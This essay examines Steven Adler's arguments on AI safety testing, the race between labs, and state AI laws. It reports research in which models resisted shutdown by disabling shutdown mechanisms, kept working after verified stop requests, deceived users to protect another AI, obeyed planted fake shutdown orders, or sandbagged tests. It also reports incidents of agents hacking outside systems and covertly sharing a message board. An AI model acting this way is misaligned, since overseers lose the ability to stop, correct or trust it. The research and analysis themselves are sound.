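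Quanta Magazine objects to a similar experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception. The researchers told a chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost", then gave it a company email that announced its replacement and explained how it could copy itself to another server. If the prompt provides both a motive and a method, the result may show only that the model follows a script. Adler scripted less of his test, but he also made up the replacement.

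Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems evade control, gave models problems to solve and warned them that a shutdown might interrupt the work. Some of them disabled the shutdown mechanism. Critics said the instructions conflicted because they told the models both to finish and to allow shutdown. Palisade ran more than a hundred further experiments in response. In one, according to Futurism, the prompt used the words "MUST allow yourself to be shut down" and applied them even to an unfinished task. Models still resisted shutdown under the clearer wording. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that the whole programme included more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, with resistance reaching 97 percent under explicit instructions not to interfere.

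Simple ambiguity can't explain rates like that, but a drive to survive isn't the obvious explanation either. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's post on the results, reports that when models explained their behavior, they often said they needed to complete the task. Others said they had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when they had been instructed to allow it.

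o3 passed Adler's test but had some of the worst results in Palisade's. A general survival drive should have appeared in both. More likely, o3's reasoning draws on OpenAI's safety policies when a diver is in danger, but not when a set of problems is half-finished.

Researchers can also deliberately train models to preserve themselves, which gives some idea of what a stable disposition would look like. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving and then tested in 36 new scenarios about shutdown and replacement. The trait carried over, most strongly in models whose training examples gave explicit first-person reasons for continuing. Training can therefore produce a self-preserving tendency that persists in new situations, but this doesn't show that ordinary training had produced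 one in GPT-4o.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini et al., 2026) is the closest follow-up to Adler's design. Migliarini and colleagues ask a model to judge a software upgrade, sometimes giving the model the role of the system in use and sometimes that of the proposed replacement. A model that invents switching costs when it is the incumbent and dismisses the same costs when it is the newcomer is not judging on the merits. Comparing the two roles controls well for honest doubts about the new software, but it can't distinguish a drive for self-preservation from role-play, because a model playing an incumbent would argue the same way.

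Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect another AI when their own survival was not at stake. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that all seven acted to protect the other AI in some runs, for example by deceiving the user or disabling the shutdown. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing human patterns of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either would fit the role-play explanation better than a drive for self-preservation.

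Mitchell rejects the idea of a survival instinct but says that models with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

### Shutdown tests on newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. The researchers inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents doing programming work and checked whether seven models stopped. Each model could verify a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6 percent on another (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers.

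The researchers also ran the benchmark tasks without the signature check. In another test, they hid false shutdown requests in files the models had to read. The right response was to continue the task. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Kept working, with signature check | Kept working, without it | False requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
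| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Much of the models' apparent resistance may therefore be doubt about who is asking. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the requests to stop that it could not verify, but none of those it could, and it obeyed only one fake request. Gemini reliably stopped when its operator asked, but it also stopped for nearly anyone who planted a message. The signature check may not fully explain the difference, since its instructions also told the models that they could choose to stop.

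In 61 percent of the failures in the developer sessions, the model confirmed that the request was genuine and still kept working. Models mostly cited unfinished work or suspicion of the request, and a wish to survive was not among the main categories of reasons. Kimi was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and ordered to stop, but it took the warning as a reason to hurry. The stated reasons may not be the real causes, though, and in more than half the failures on one benchmark, the model gave no reason.

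These results are better explained by misunderstanding and excessive attachment to the task than by a survival drive. But Biyani and colleagues did not test Adler's case, in which a safer system is ready to take over and a user's life depends on the switch. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that a model's choice to keep running does not demonstrate a motive or an intention, and this applies to Adler's study too.

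### When the model knows it is a test

When Adler showed ChatGPT the ScubaGPT scenario and asked whether it was a test, it said yes almost every time. He accepted that this could make his results less worrying, because the model might choose differently in a real emergency. A model could also hide bad behaviour whenever it recognises a test, so o3's good result needs the same caution as GPT-4o's bad one.

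The near-100 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Asking whether something is a test is a leading question, and a model that can answer correctly when asked may not have considered the question when it made its choice. It would help to know how often ChatGPT calls an ordinary conversation a test when asked the same question.

Biyani and colleagues addressed this problem by building some of their tests from real developers' sessions, which outside judges found much harder to recognise as tests. If models stop only because they know someone is watching, these tests should have produced the most resistance. They produced less than Terminal-Bench 2 and more than the other benchmark. This is weak evidence because the kinds of work also differed, but it gives no sign that recognising the tests was preventing widespread resistance.

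### Crash tests at ten miles an hour

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler calls testing "today's most important AI safety process". He complains that companies do too little of it, and in September 2025 he compared them with carmakers on a Lawfare podcast, *The State of AI Safety with Steven Adler* (Frazier and Adler, 2025). American testers drive a car into a wall at 35 miles an hour. He said some AI companies would rather not know how their product does at that speed, so they drive it at 10 and report that all is well. Or they announce that there is no evidence the car can roll over, and conclude that they don't need a rollover test.

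He exempts OpenAI and Anthropic in one important area, biological and chemical weapons. Both reported that their newest models, without safeguards, could help someone with an ordinary science background do more harm with such weapons. Adler finds this credible because it was not in the companies' interest to admit it. His comparison also assumes a standard measure like miles per hour, but AI testing has no agreed unit for how hard a company has pushed its model.

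Developers can test a model more rigorously by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on a dangerous subject to see how capable it could become. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler wrote that only OpenAI had committed to this. He called the commitment laudable, but could not tell from public reports whether the company was keeping it. He has also suggested that fine-tuning might reduce sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

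A reader objected that even this would not reveal a model's full ability, because people keep building better tools around a model after its release. Adler agreed that tools matter, and said that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. Another commenter, who had worked on dangerous capability evaluations since 2022, recalled warning at the time that the evaluations would be "worse than useless" without fine-tuning, and said colleagues had agreed to get to fine-tuning eventually.

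The *Financial Times* supplied evidence for Adler's suspicion in April 2025 when it reported that OpenAI had run the promised fine-tuned tests only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model cutting edge, according to Architecture & Governance's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had only three weeks to test o3 and o4-mini, and said that more time would probably have revealed further abilities.

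OpenAI did later run tests of this kind. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and retrain, it fine-tuned the model to see whether a malicious user could make it dangerous. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. This partly answers Adler, although the case for such a test is strongest when a model is downloadable. METR's review had a narrow scope and was done under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account.

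### Watching models inside the company

Adler thinks the riskiest moment may come before release, when staff first use a new model to write code, including the security code meant to contain it. In April 2025, in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, he asked companies to log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming, and follow up on what they find. He compares an AI company to a laboratory handling pathogens, whereas a carmaker can test a faulty prototype on its own lot without hurting anyone outside. When a reader suggested a test flight as a better comparison, Adler replied that he also wanted to convey that a breach of containment might be irreversible.

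AI agents have already endangered outsiders by breaking into Hugging Face's systems, an incident David Robinson cited when he resigned. Logs would help a company reconstruct such a break-in but would not stop it. Adler proposes stopping break-ins with controls that can interrupt a model as it works, which he expects companies to need soon.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators access. Anthropic's October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. These terms are clearly better than those METR had accepted from OpenAI a year earlier. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for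 publication delays.

People with this kind of access could find out whether a promised test took place and whether anyone reads the logs. Adler had to guess at both from published reports. But OpenAI's evaluators work within a scope agreed with the company, and neither arrangement creates a standard test that would let the public compare developers. Government testing has a similar weakness. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a US testing programme in May 2026, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* describes the new agreements as voluntary.

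## The race between AI developers and the rules Adler proposed

Adler says AI companies test too little because they are racing each other. A developer that tests for an extra month reaches customers a month later than a rival that doesn't. He expressed this worry most bluntly in a January 2025 post about leaving OpenAI, where he called the AGI race "a very risky gamble".

### The argument behind the phrase

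In the post, as Nolan quotes it, Adler argues that no lab has a solution to alignment today, and that the faster the labs race, the less likely anyone is to find one in time. A lab that really wants to be careful can't fix this alone, because others "can still cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously", which pushes everyone to speed up. If he is right, the companies are relying on alignment being easy or being solved in a hurry, and people who never agreed to that risk will share the harm if it isn't. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took a similar view, saying that even chief executives in the race had put a significant probability on the winner causing human extinction.

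The second step is the easiest to dispute. Going slower helps only if companies spend the extra time on alignment, and some of what they need to learn may come only from building and releasing stronger systems. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-3, on the grounds that a company that releases a system finds out what doesn't work and can improve it. He accepts this up to a point, past which releasing a system would be irresponsible however much the company might learn. The strength of the objection depends a good deal on how close companies are to that point.

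The third step gained support on the day he posted, when Altman called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor in DeepSeek and said OpenAI would move up some of its releases. That April, TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* (2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the rush to release o3 had cut the time for testing it to under a week, a change sources called "reckless". OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 shows that a company can delay one model, but Adler's claim is about a company that goes slower on every model while its rivals don't.

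Companies could in principle agree to slow down together, but Adler thinks the first to suggest it takes a risk. In his hypothetical example, an AI company privately favours tighter controls on chip exports to China. If it asks its rivals to join a public statement, one of them can tell Nvidia, which sells them all chips, and gain favour while the first company loses it.

OpenAI's "merge and assist" clause offers another way out of the race, but only if another company wants the help. Labenz suggested that Google would happily buy OpenAI for $300 billion. Adler would rather have fewer companies in the race, since each new one makes coordination harder and spreads safety researchers more thinly. He also understood why people would suspect that such a merger was a way to escape competition.

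### Races to the bottom and to the top

In a race to the bottom, rivals loosen safeguards in turn, each reasoning that the others already have. Adler saw some of this at OpenAI, where he says another developer allowing a use without a particular guardrail was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would allow it too. The reasoning is sensible enough at each step, because one more supplier adds little harm if people can already get the same thing elsewhere. But each company that loosens a rule makes the next company's decision look more harmless, and the industry can end up with practices that none of them would have chosen at the start.

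This is some of his best evidence, since he took part in those decisions. However, he doesn't name a rule that OpenAI dropped for this reason. He also attributes the company's growing permissiveness to better filters, which let it block harmful requests without banning whole categories of use. Either cause could explain the decision to allow erotica.

He also expects companies that fall behind to take larger risks. A company that would certainly be beaten if it worked carefully has little to lose by trying a dangerous shortcut, and the public bears most of the damage if the shortcut goes wrong. Ideally a company that was losing badly would drop out, but he sees nothing that would make it do so. The July 2026 safety grades from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, loosely fit his expectation. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek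 and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But Meta, which also trails the leaders, rose from sixth to fourth. Smaller developers may also score lower because they have fewer people to work on safety.

Anthropic has argued that competition can instead make developers more careful. On this view, if a careful developer stays at the frontier, customers and recruits will prefer it, regulators will hold it up as an example, and rivals will have to match it. There is some evidence for this, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. Anthropic has also come under pressure itself. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, publicly criticised the tests Anthropic used to rule out dangerous skill at AI research.

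Adler answered in April 2025 with *Don't rely on a race to the top*. He agrees that competition fixes problems customers can see, citing Altman's promise of quick fixes when ChatGPT became unreliable. But he says pressure to be safer does not guarantee that nobody acts unsafely. He calls this gap the "adoption problem" and points out that Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's. He acknowledges that Anthropic had never claimed a race to the top would be enough. He wants people to pair "race to the top" with another phrase, "lifting up the floor".

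The distinction matters if a single badly controlled system could cause a catastrophe, because everyone's safety then depends on the least careful developer. A race to the top may not make that developer more careful. Customers also won't complain about a flaw they can't detect, such as a model that hides its abilities from testers.

Later events count against Anthropic's theory more strongly than Adler's criticism did. Axios reports that the institute's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Adler had worried that other companies would be slow to follow Anthropic's lead, but Anthropic also loosened its own rules. The institute's grades involve judgement and it has a cause to promote, but anyone can check whether a company has removed a written commitment.

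### Pace, and AI that does AI research

The staff who worried in 2023 about starting a race thought GPT-4 might be, in Adler's words, "the firing gun at the starting line". He thinks they were right. Once GPT-4 was released, many people had commercial reasons to start a race, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was delighted to have made Google "dance". Adler grants that consumers benefited when Google invested more. GPT-4 was not the only cause, though. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT on a weaker model because it didn't consider GPT-4 safe enough yet, and Adler says it is harder to explain why the company launched ChatGPT at all, and so quickly.

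His larger concern about pace is AI that does the work of AI researchers. He had seen no rigorous analysis of this at OpenAI, and he wanted the company to explain what pace it expected, what would hold progress back, and why it believed the result would be safe. He also wanted a government or an international body to check that the analysis existed and made sense.

Labenz pressed Adler on OpenAI's recent report that o3 could reproduce more than 40 percent of a set of code changes made by the company's research engineers, while earlier models had managed almost none. Adler wasn't sure how much to read into this. He knew some of the people publicising such results and didn't think they were just hyping a product. But he was more interested in asking "if this is true, then what", which people can work on before they agree about the forecast.

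By November 2026 there was better evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Later that month, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the time horizons of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase each year if that continued. METR had switched to harder tasks, so the early and late figures are only roughly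 comparable.

These findings are evidence against the view of colleagues who trusted that progress would stay slow. They don't settle whether companies can keep control of faster progress. The first study also covers Anthropic, while Adler was describing OpenAI. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which supports Adler's view that someone outside the company should check such analyses. The public still has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

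### Why he thinks the contest with China has no finish line

LawAI rejects the usual objection to slowing down, which is that China won't slow down. As LawAI describes it, the argument is that the first country to build AI smarter than people will dominate the world, perhaps permanently, so the United States has to race and win.

Adler says he thought about this constantly on the AGI Readiness team, and in May 2025 he replied with *Contain and verify*. Even if the United States reaches AGI first, and does so safely, China can still get there later. If Chinese AI could disrupt American nuclear command and control even a small percentage of the time, it would hardly help that American AI could disrupt China's more reliably. Each country therefore wants to stop the other from ever gaining certain capabilities, and being first doesn't achieve that.

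Adler argues that the contest can end only if one side stops and the other can confirm it. Methods for confirming that a country isn't building AGI are badly under-researched. They would also be useful before anyone wins, since countries that can check on each other can agree to slow down.

One reader answered that China would never accept yielding. Adler suggested that both countries might instead agree to build powerful AI only through an international collaboration, with each giving up building it alone. Another reader argued that containment really means stopping superintelligence everywhere on Earth. Adler did not disagree, and said he wanted people who favour a race to see how much winning would take and to notice that the same tools would support cooperation.

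His argument shows that a lead is not enough, though it may still be useful. He says that getting China to yield might take a "truly dominant" one. A country six months ahead that waits two months before each of three new models loses its whole lead, unless its rival also waits or depends on copying it. Because of this risk, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes both extending the American lead, to allow more time for managing risks, and developing verification technology.

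Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes a race with no visible endpoint, as Adler does. It adds that AGI is less central to the thinking of leading Chinese developers, who treat AI more as a means to economic growth. If so, some of the American urgency comes from misreading China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged in July that binding, enforceable agreements were probably not possible yet. It recommended that each country reduce risks on its own, for its own security, while the two keep talking. That would leave Adler's verification problem unsolved.

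### The minimum testing period

Adler proposed a more modest measure than a treaty in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, on 16 April 2025: a minimum testing period for frontier AI. Every frontier developer would have to spend a set time testing a new model for safety, so a careful company would no longer fall behind one that rushed. He told Labenz that minimum requirements could also cover the number of staff, the computing power, and which dangers a company tests for and how. He called the idea "far from a panacea".

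A rule about time is easy to check, but a company can wait out the required period while doing little testing. The rule also imposes an equal delay only on the developers it covers. A developer in another country could keep working, which raises the problem of China again.

Adler was more worried about how the company would use the model internally during the wait. If a model can't go on sale for two months, staff may spend those months using it for sensitive work while the public doesn't know it exists. He proposed requiring companies to run safety tests on a new leading model before using it for anything else.

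This improves the proposal, but the break-in at Hugging Face exposed another gap. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi) reports that the break-in happened during a cybersecurity test, and that OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models in training had shared what amounted to a message board for months. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also hacked other companies from supposedly secure internal environments. A longer testing period would not have prevented an attack that happened during a test, and it could give models more time to carry out such attacks. Any minimum testing period would therefore need rules for how companies contain and monitor models during testing.

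### Liability, audits and the new state laws

Adler offered liability as an alternative for people who dislike fixed testing times. California's SB 1047 would have required companies training very expensive models to put a safety and security plan on record. A court could have held a company liable if its model caused a catastrophe and the company had acted unreasonably, for instance by ignoring its own plan. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Adler understood OpenAI's position to be that such rules should be federal, but he doubted that the company would have backed a federal version.

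Liability leaves companies free to choose their own methods, but it works badly against the danger Adler fears most. A company that expects to go out of business if it loses the race has little reason to fear a lawsuit, and no company could pay for the damage from a true catastrophe.

Adler was surprised by how quickly ambitions for regulation had shrunk. In 2023 Altman told Congress that frontier training should need something like a licence. Two years later Altman had dropped the idea, and the world had settled for voluntary commitments that companies sometimes broke without telling anyone. Adler thought the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was the measure most likely to have legal force soon. If it could be effectively enforced, he expected many companies to lobby against it, refuse to sign, or keep products out of Europe. He was too pessimistic about how many would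 sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

American states have since passed laws that address some of the same issues. The table's information on these laws comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | Status | What it requires |
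|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | A safety plan on record, with liability for catastrophes after unreasonable conduct |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
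| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |

In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, made a case for it very close to Adler's. He wrote that companies know their own best practices better than regulators do, but that cybersecurity has shown that they race to the bottom without enforcement. The law's penalties are too small to deter a company that thinks a faster launch could save it. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest of them.

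Audits have made the most progress. Miles Brundage, Adler's former boss, founded a nonprofit in January 2026 to argue that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework", according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Brundage and more than 30 co-authors proposed four levels of audit, from a time-limited check of one system to continuous verification that should work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. By October, California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

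An audit needs a standard to check against, and the standards are still weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal for federal rules for being far more precise about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds, or who the assessors would be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the White House's AI deal. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, but the question is still a good one.

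Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which develops standards and assessments for safe practices in frontier AI development, according to MATS's *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*, a profile of one of its researchers. Assessing a company's practices could cover things that testing a finished model misses, such as how the company contains a model during training. His work there gives Adler a professional stake in the kind of rules he recommends.

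Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed forming a joint standards body of their own, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against it, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Adoption would again be a problem, since a voluntary body can't bind a large developer that doesn't join. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, reported that the federal government was also negotiating voluntary standards for new models that summer.

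### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In his interview with Labenz, Adler said he thought some leaders of AI companies saw the race as dangerous and would rather not be in it, but believed they couldn't stop alone. He wished the companies would say so publicly but didn't expect them to, because admitting it would be politically unwise. He doubted they were saying it even to governments in private.

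On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The employees asked for the means to slow down, which is close to Adler's point that verification must exist before anyone can rely on an agreement.

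Amodei went into detail in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The wait resembles Adler's minimum testing period, and it directly addresses the weakness he had identified because it restricts what a company does with a model internally. The resemblance isn't evidence that Adler influenced the proposal, since a compulsory wait is a fairly obvious remedy for a race and Amodei had been running one of the racing companies for years.

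Based on METR's figures, if time horizons double every 3.6 months, a rival that ignored the waiting rule could lengthen its models' horizon by roughly 45 percent in 60 days and 75 percent in 90. A company would find it hard to accept that alone, but much easier if its rivals had to wait too. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Rules that only the largest developers can afford to follow would protect those developers' position, whatever their motives. Thresholds like New York's reduce that problem by exempting companies with less revenue, but they also exempt a small developer that builds a dangerous model.
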